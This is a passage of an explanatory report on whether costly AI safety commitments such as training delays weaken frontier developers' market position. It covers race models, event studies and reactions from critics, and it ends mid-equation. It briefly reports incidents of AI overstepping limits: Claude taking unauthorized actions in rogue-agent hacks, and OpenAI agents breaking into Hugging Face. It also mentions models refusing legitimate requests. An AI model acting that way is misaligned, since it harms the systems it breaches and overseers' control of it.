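# Whether costly safety commitments reduce AI firms' market position

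## What a costly safety commitment is, and what market position means

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted the time to tighten its security and improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.

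No rule required Anthropic's rivals to wait with it. Researchers and investors disagree about whether a company that holds back in this way loses ground to companies that do not. Frontier developers, the handful of firms that train models at or near the highest current capability, sell access to their models through subscriptions and usage charges, and spend much of what they earn and borrow on building better ones. These models can help people mount cyberattacks, and some have acted against their developers' instructions in tests. Developers respond with testing, monitoring, security work and sometimes delay, all of which use resources they could otherwise use to compete. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to last if it weakens a firm's market position, but it may spread without a law if customers, staff and investors reward it.

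### What a commitment can use up

A costly safety commitment is a safety practice for which a firm gives up sales, or uses money, staff, time or compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) that it could have used to compete.

Delay is the most visible form of costly commitment. A developer can start training late, release a finished model late, or hold a model back from its own staff. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, reported that Anthropic had put off full internal use of one advanced model while it ran more tests. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so limiting internal use slows that work. How much a delay matters depends on how close the rivals are, because six weeks is about half of a three-month lead but just over a tenth of a one-year lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,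 wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Staff and compute are harder to put a dollar figure on. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. Their salaries understate the cost, since the same people could have been improving the product. Compute is also scarce. Bret Taylor, chairman of Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, spoke of a "shortage of compute" in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. A firm that cannot readily buy more capacity has to take each hour of safety testing from training or from paying customers.

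Other measures change what the customer gets. A model may refuse requests that look dangerous, including legitimate ones from chemists or security engineers. A developer may run a second program over conversations to detect misuse, which uses compute and can slow the answer. It may also keep customers' data for a time so that staff can investigate abuse, which may lead a bank or hospital with strict confidentiality rules to buy elsewhere. AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. The tax can be negative, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and probably easier to sell.

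Finally, a firm can give up the sale itself. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer can also turn down a contract because of how the customer, such as an army or a police force, plans to use the model. A refused contract has a price, but nobody outside the firm, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what a withheld model would have earned.

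Many pledges cost a company almost nothing when it makes them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Writing one takes some staff time, but the framework becomes a costly commitment only when one of its conditions applies and the company stops, waits or spends as a result. Publicly supporting a law also costs a company little until the law passes.

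The same test also applies to measures that look expensive. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make its models and technical secrets harder to steal, but any company with valuable secrets would pay for some of that protection anyway. Only the part beyond ordinary self-interest counts as a cost of the commitment, and outsiders can rarely tell how large that part is.

A safety commitment sometimes becomes costly only when a company starts to carry it out. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the developers with letting evaluators in but argues that they have stopped short of full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. On that account, the pledge cost little to make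 but would be costly to fulfil completely.

### Four measures of market position

Market position is a firm's standing against its rivals. The most direct measure is the firm's share of what customers spend on AI in a given market. That share depends on how the analyst defines the market, since a company can lead in coding tools but trail in consumer chat.

Run rate, the figure that AI companies quote most often, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Run rate can be well above booked revenue. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of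 2026, or $40 billion over a year at that pace, and a run rate of $50 billion for September. In a growing firm the latest month exceeds the quarter's average, which accounts for at least some of the difference. Each company also picks its own formula, so comparisons between firms' run rates are rough.

The capability gap is the distance between a firm's best model and its rivals' best model, measured in test scores or in the months the trailing firm needs to catch up. Access to capital is how much money a firm can raise and on what terms. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. In its latest funding round, OpenAI cut the amount it sought and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was lower than it had aimed for.

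A firm can rise on one of these measures and fall on another. OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, but its terms with investors had worsened by early December. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the same quarter, to about $17 billion, but its shares then fell 26.5% in the four days after their debut.

The measures also respond to a safety commitment at different speeds. Anthropic's delay could not reduce its November sales, because customers were paying for models already on the market. If the delay does harm, the harm should appear first in the capability gap, when a rival releases a better model in 2027, and only later in spending, if customers switch. Revenue measured a month after a delay will therefore tend to show no harm, even if harm comes later.

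### Costs borne alone and costs that rivals share

Unilateral restraint means holding back while rivals are free not to. Suppose one developer leads another by twelve weeks. If the leader alone waits six weeks, its lead shrinks to six. If a law makes both wait six weeks, the lead stays at twelve, though both receive revenue later and may lose ground to developers the law doesn't cover. A shared cost can therefore be large in dollars but have little effect on market position.

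Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors, while its chief executive, Amodei, wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference would make sense if he thinks Anthropic can manage a long wait only when its competitors wait too, but he may simply want a short trial first.

A safety commitment that one firm makes alone can become a shared cost if its rivals copy it, at least where they do what they have promised. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally". OpenAI then made the same commitment, and a White House accord with the large developers encouraged similar steps. Amodei calls this kind of process a race to the top, claiming that one firm's good safety practice pushes rivals to copy it. Legislation spreads the cost more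 firmly, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026 and that only a few jurisdictions had written them into law.

### The missing counterfactual

Measuring the cost of a commitment requires knowing what the firm would have earned without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and comparing the firm's figures before and after the commitment does not reveal it.

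OpenAI's autumn shows why a stall in growth after a company withholds a model may not be due to that decision. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, and its run rate was $50 billion both that month and at the end of November. The people who gave the Wall Street Journal those figures blamed the weak reception of a later model, GPT-6.2, and the rate might have stalled even if Astra had gone on sale. OpenAI's internal outlook is a rough stand-in for what would have happened if it had released Astra. The November figure was nearly 20% below that outlook, which implies that the company had expected a little over $60 billion. But such forecasts are often optimistic, so the whole shortfall can't be attributed to withholding Astra.

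Revenue growth is just as easy to misread. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026, yet Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Both can be true, since a firm can grow very fast and still grow more slowly than it would have without those sacrifices. But Amodei has an interest in the claim, and nobody can observe how much Anthropic gave up. thezvi thinks Anthropic accepts near-term costs on some occasions and not on others.

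In most industries, a researcher would compare the firm with similar firms that made no commitment. In AI, there are few such firms, and they are the rivals that stand to gain. If a customer leaves the cautious firm for a rival, the firm's sales fall and the rival's rise, so the gap between them overstates how much the firm lost by making the commitment.

### Event studies

For companies whose shares trade publicly, financial economists have another way to stand in for the counterfactual. An event study measures how a share price moved on an announcement, net of the market's own move. The researcher takes a period before the event, usually some months of daily prices, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market. That relationship predicts the share's return on the day of the event as though there had been no news. The difference is the abnormal return:

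abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly the share responds to the market. The researcher then checks whether the abnormal return is large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings. If it is, and no other news arrived, the abnormal return is an estimate of how much investors think the announcement changed the firm's value.

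On the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose 15.86% while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With a set to zero and b to one, the abnormal return is about 14.4%. If the share normally moves twice as far as the index, it is about 13%. Either way, investors seem at first sight to have welcomed the delay.

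The inference is weak. Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks, so there was too little history to estimate a or b, or to say what an ordinary day looked like. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise, which had reached 10.5% by midday, to a general rebound in AI shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article for German investors, also mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and the addition of the shares to MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which obliges funds tracking those indexes to buy. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated bulletin, listed the index news as positive for sentiment and the delay as negative. The delay may have lowered the price by several points while other factors raised it.

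Even a clean event study measures only investors' expectations on one day, and those expectations may be wrong. A company's value can also rise while its standing against rivals falls, for example if the announcement makes investors think a costly accident has become less likely.

### Who the frontier developers are

An event study needs a share price, and in December 2026 one of the largest developers still has none.

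| Developer | Models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT, sold mainly through ChatGPT | Private |
| Google | Gemini | Part of Alphabet, which is listed |
| Meta | Muse | Listed |
| xAI | Grok | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 |

Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the leading Chinese developers.

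OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a 2026 debut. Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) reported in late November that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance of an official IPO announcement by June 2027 at about 28%, down from more than 50% at the start of the month.

A listing does not always give researchers a usable price. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so when their shares move on news about an AI model, the move also reflects how investors expect the news to affect advertising. SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite services. Its AI division brought in $7.6 billion of the group's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026), but that division rents out computing power as well as running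 xAI. Anthropic is the only developer in the table whose share price mainly reflects the sale of its own models, and that price dates from 19 November.

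## The case that a firm which holds back alone loses ground

Share prices provide almost no evidence yet of how restraint affects an AI developer, so the case that a firm loses ground by holding back alone rests mainly on reasoning about races between developers. Safety work takes time and compute, rivals use that time to improve their models, and customers and investors tend to favour whoever is ahead.

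Many people inside the industry accept this reasoning. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that no single company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (here, racing ahead) whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.

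### The race model

The best-known formal version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a number that falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

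score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions make a good outcome more likely if the team wins, but they make the team less likely to win.

Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so when the maximum capability µ is large, the most capable team usually wins and cutting safety gains little.

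In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies, where high enmity would mean that a firm considers losing the market almost as bad as a catastrophe.

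Suppose two teams compete, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the winner's AI always works. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%, which more than makes up for the 10% risk of disaster if it wins. The other team has the same reason to cut safety. Both keep cutting until the added risk from a further cut would cancel out the gain in the chance of winning, at a safety level of 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

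Each team still wins half the time, as it did at the start, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%. If only one team returned to complete safety, it would win just one race in eight.

When n teams have no information about capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. Halving enmity, e, in the two-team example therefore returns both teams to complete safety. Adding teams usually reduces safety.

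Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. It is 42% when every team knows every capability, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

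With full information, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A trailing team can overtake only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the capability gap. The leader can deter it by choosing a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 with a lead of 0.8, but only 0.2 with a lead of 0.2.

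The full-information version probably fits frontier developers best, since they publish test results and can try each other's products. If so, the amount a firm can hold back without falling behind is roughly proportional to its lead. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they would be able to hold back only a little.

### A simple two-firm contest

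In the race model the highest score takes everything. In most markets a lead only improves a firm's odds, and economists often describe this with a contest formula. Suppose two equally strong firms each spend a share s of their effort on safety and the rest on competing. Firm 1's chance of winning is

(1 − s₁)^r / [(1 − s₁)^r + (1 − s₂)^r]

The exponent r measures how much a small lead in effort affects a firm's chance of winning. At r = 1, a firm's chance equals its share of the total competing effort. As r grows, a firm with slightly more effort wins far more often, and at very high values it almost always wins. The table gives the cautious firm's chance of winning when its rival spends nothing on safety.

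| r | Cautious firm spends 10% on safety | Cautious firm spends 20% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 44% |
| 2 | 45% | 39% |
| 5 | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |

The percentages can also be read as market shares. In a market worth $100 billion a year, a firm that alone spends 10% on safety would lose about $2.6 billion a year at r = 1 and about $13 billion at r = 5. If both firms spend 10%, each has 50% of the market at any value of r.

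The disagreement about cost could therefore depend entirely on r. r would be high if customers can easily compare models and switch to the best one within days, and low if contracts, habit or a wish for several suppliers keep them from switching. Nobody has measured it for frontier AI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures a lead in months instead. In this model, three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, for a commercial prize that one of them will win. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. When the three are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one falls six weeks behind, its chance drops to about 31% under Gan's formula.

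Deeper restraint weakens a company's position much more. In Gan's model, if one company alone cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 10%, its rivals respond by cutting theirs slightly, to 46%. The cautious company then finishes almost ten months after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls to about 19%.

The public also gains little from one company's restraint. Gan starts from a scenario in which the race carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one company holds back, that falls to 68%, and if all three accept the same limit, it falls to 52%. On this account, a company that holds back alone gives up a lot for less than a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

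These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of what a real firm would lose. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then chose a value for a head start that would make them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies face an incentive that strong.

### Why a lead may be worth more in AI than elsewhere

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in June 2026 that developers recoup "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release (quoted in Willison 2026). Once rivals catch up, profit margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves a developer less time to earn the higher margins. Ball seems to have had in mind government limits on who may use new models, but the reasoning also applies to a voluntary delay.

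The cost of a delay depends on when rivals release their next models. If a model would lead for 26 weeks and a rival's next release has a fixed date, a six-week delay shortens the lead by 23%. If the new model would have earned $10 billion more than the old one over those 26 weeks, the delay costs about $2.3 billion. The firm loses only the extra earnings, because it keeps selling the old model during the delay. If rivals are also running late, the lead may start later but last as long, and the loss is much smaller. Ball gives no figures in the passage, and how long leads last in practice is a separate question.

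A second argument is that limits on internal use slow a firm's work on its next model. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

If a new model makes research 20% faster, a firm that waits 60 days before using it for research ends up about 10 days behind where it would have been. If the model doubles the speed of research, the firm ends up 30 days behind. By the same arithmetic, the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would set it back by between about two days and a week. The delay grows as models become more useful to researchers, and a firm that waits with every new model loses time with each one.

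Early leads could last if AI research speeds up during the race. Gan assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start, so the second half of the progress takes only about 3 of the 18 months. A company a few months behind near the end would then face a rival moving much faster. It is uncertain whether real research will speed up this sharply.

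Rivals can also pick up the business that a cautious firm refuses. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This is the clearest case of a rival gaining directly from a refusal, although Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the following days.

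### What firms did on this belief

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written this reasoning into their policies for handling dangerous models. Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels and the protections each one required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

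Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic was therefore arguing that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe as well as lose its position.

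The new policy ties delay to what competitors do, but only for "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

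The race models describe a case between these two, in which a careless rival is level with Anthropic. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but it keeps some duties whatever its rivals do, such as protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report containing this argument.

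In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still included the commitments about competitors.

OpenAI had made a narrower change in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

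OpenAI's clause concerns how strong its safeguards should be, while Anthropic's concerns whether to wait at all. OpenAI's conditions would always keep it more careful than the rival it was responding to, so it would still bear some extra cost. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

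### Testing the argument

The argument is most convincing if one firm wins and stays ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume this, since in their model the race ends when the first team finishes. But in the present market, several developers sell at once, customers can switch, and each new generation of models gives a trailing firm another chance. A firm that comes second in one round still has revenue to spend on the next. The assumption would become more realistic if research by AI systems let an early leader gain a permanent lead.

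The models also leave out a gain to slower firms, which can use the compute they don't spend on research to serve customers. The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from doing so. When developers are short of compute, a firm that postponed a training run could sell some of that capacity in the meantime. Extra testing would not free up compute, and might use more.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases catastrophic risks for the racer too, that supporters of racing overestimate its gains, and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If this is right, racing is not always the better choice for a self-interested player. This weakens the case for racing more than it weakens the claim that a firm loses ground by holding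 back alone, because a firm could be wise to slow down and still lose customers by doing so.

The policy changes show what executives fear, or at least what reason they were willing to give, but not that a firm which paused would have lost its position. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen". Executives' belief has some weight because they see sales figures and customer conversations that outsiders do not. But they also had a motive to accept an argument that released them from an expensive promise.

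Fear of losing can change behaviour even where the danger is unclear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%.

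In an exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. The evidence that being behind mattered is weak, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The game's rules gave unsafe players a speed advantage, so the results cannot show whether cautious AI companies fall behind.

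Both companies have since held back without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic announced its six-week delay nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it has paused internal training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements slow the release of models. Either the two companies thought they could bear the commercial loss from a short delay, or they thought the danger was serious enough to accept a larger loss.

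According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI said that it stopped training and testing its most powerful models in September despite losing ground to competitors. It said this while calling for shared safety thresholds, so that cautious companies would not be worse off commercially. A firm that wants limits on its rivals has a reason to stress how much acting alone has hurt its position.

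## The case that safety wins business, or that restraint protects the leaders

Some people reject the claim that restraint weakens a firm's market position. Amodei and others think a careful firm earns back much of what safety costs it, because customers and staff prefer it and rivals end up copying it. Critics of the leading developers think those companies want a slowdown because it would hold back the firms behind them.

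### The race to the top

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety. In his November essay, he credited "market-like forces" with spreading a practice from one company to the others. He added that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

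His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

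The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that it could mislead. A candidate may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, and the other company will then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Rivals might copy the practice either way, but it did not win Anthropic a recruit if the candidate would have joined anyway for the pay or the research.

### Customers, liability and accidents

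Business customers could also reward caution. A bank that lets a model act inside its systems needs the model to do what staff asked and nothing more. If the model deletes records or exposes personal data, the bank has to repair the damage and may face claims from the people affected. It may therefore pay more for a model less likely to cause such harm.

Developers face liability claims too. From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). An injured person then does not have to show that the maker was careless, so caution helps the maker mainly by preventing harm. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, favours liability based on fault, under which a developer also benefits from proving that it took reasonable care. Outside evaluators might supply that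 proof. The investor Gavin Baker said in September that they could become important in limiting AI companies' future liability, according to Asianet Newsable.

Accidents also use up time and staff. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security conditions before returning to its old work.

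If an accident would set a firm back 12 weeks, a six-week safety delay saves time overall only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 50 percentage points, which few delays could do. If the accident would set the firm back a year, the same delay has to lower the chance by only about 12 points. Avoiding accidents is therefore a much better reason for a few days of extra testing than for a long delay, unless an accident would also drive away customers or bring large lawsuits.

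### When rivals copy

A firm's disadvantage from working on safety shrinks as its rivals also put effort into it. In the two-firm contest described earlier, with r at 5, a firm that devotes 10% of its effort to safety has a 37% chance of winning if its rival devotes none, and a 43% chance if its rival devotes 5%.

Safety promises can spread quickly between firms. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators within a day of Amodei's September essay, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Both companies have found the promise harder to carry out. It is also hard to tell whether one firm has copied another. Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind share features with Anthropic's, but that the companies may have developed them separately under similar regulatory pressure.

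When rivals copy a safety practice, the firm that introduced it loses any advantage the practice gave it, along with any disadvantage. If researchers join Anthropic because of a practice that no other company has, they lose that reason to choose it once the others adopt the practice. The same is true of customers. A firm could keep a commercial gain only by introducing new practices faster than rivals copied the old ones, or by building a reputation that lasts after they are copied.

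Amodei accepts that caution can reduce Anthropic's commercial lead. In October he wrote on X that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The same post quotes a warning in Anthropic's listing prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A prospectus has to disclose risks, so the warning doesn't show how much of a slowdown Anthropic expects.

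In his September essay, Amodei also distinguishes practices that a firm can adopt alone, such as embedded evaluators, from those that need coordination. He wanted companies to agree on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law made this difficult. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some. His position is therefore closer to the race argument than the phrase "race to the top" suggests, because he thinks the market rewards some safety practices but doesn't rely on it to reward delay.

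### What buyers can see

Customers can reward a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. Capability failures are easy to see. If one model cannot fix a piece of software and another can, the customer finds out in an afternoon and switches. Serious safety failures are rare, so customers learn little about them from their own experience.

Suppose one model causes serious harm once in a million sessions and another twice in a million. A company that runs 100,000 sessions a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no such harm that year with the safer model and an 82% chance with the other, so most companies of that size would see none with either. By contrast, if one model completes 90% of tasks and another 85%, a trial of a thousand tasks will usually show the difference.

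When a serious failure happens, customers may blame AI in general. If an AI agent leaks a company's files, the company may decide to use fewer agents, and competing developers would find it hard to prove that their own models wouldn't have done the same. Careful developers then lose business because of a careless developer's mistake, and the careless developer bears only part of the loss. This would lead every developer to spend too little on safety. It would also give developers a reason to share safety research with rivals while keeping capability research secret, since each one suffers from the others' accidents.

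The response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face fits this pattern. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and he used it to argue for a slower pace across the industry. He may be right about the danger, but following his advice would slow down companies that did not cause the accident.

The objection is weaker for failures that customers see often. They notice when a model refuses reasonable requests, ignores instructions or changes files it was told to leave alone, and a developer that reduces these problems can show the result in an ordinary trial. Customers can also react when a developer's refusal makes the news, as Claude's rise in Apple's download chart after the Defense Department dispute suggested.

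When failures are rare, buyers need someone to check companies' safety on their behalf. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in verifying commitments to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and would report incidents. Buyers could then compare companies' safety practices without waiting for an accident.

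That answer holds only if evaluators can see enough and are free to publish what they find. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for its next training run, so nobody can confirm the delay. It accepts that something probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a customer who can't verify a delay has little reason to pay extra for it.

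### The cost of setting an example

Amodei admits that his strategy involves a tradeoff, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

thezvi takes this further. In his view, Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also race to the top. Rivals then copy both races. He considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world gets a poor bargain when rivals speed up in order to reach them. And if a company can set an example from second place, it has less need to lead.

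This is mainly an argument about public safety, and Anthropic could still profit from a strategy that made the world more dangerous. But the argument implies a limit on how much the company can hold back. If Anthropic's influence depends on staying near the front, each month of lead it gives up weakens its ability to make others follow.

### The critics of September 2026

Others objected to Amodei's September essay because they thought a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. The investor Michael Burry, best known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the companies' proposals "self-serving". According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote that "competition is coming up fast" and that slowing development helps incumbents. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he meant competition from Chinese developers and open-source models, which anyone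 can download and run.

Burry also thought the warnings were good advertising. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Valuation At $965B Could Swallow Domino's, Clorox*, he dismissed the message that a company's technology is so good it could become dangerous as "hype & puffery" ahead of a stock market listing, and said it covered up slower growth. Tom's Guide replies that this is an allegation, and that Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years. OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 also fits poorly with his account, though he argues that the postponement itself makes the technology seem more powerful.

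David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones at the frontier. But according to Constantin, he also said they should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for a government approval process that would override product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them, which puts him close to the view that safety is good for business.

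Amodei has since answered part of this. thezvi quotes him as writing in November that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with it should not protect a company from claims. Amodei still disagrees with Sacks about whether liability is enough.

Townhall compares the proposals to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which it says never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. It argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of audits but a start-up cannot. It names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because Meta releases open models. But by Townhall's own figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford audit fees. The rules would hurt Meta if they made it hard to release open models at all.

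### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) offers a theory behind the critics' suspicion, describing how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. This can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market, because firms with higher costs sell less or charge more. Cutting prices to drive rivals out, by contrast, loses money at first and pays off only if they leave. The paper gives a mandatory product standard as an example, since it may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

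In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small firms sell as much as they profitably can at that price. The large firm meets the remaining demand, which economists call residual demand. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less, and the large firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost does.

It follows from the model that, at unchanged output for the large firm,

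price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost / (1 + e / (m × k))

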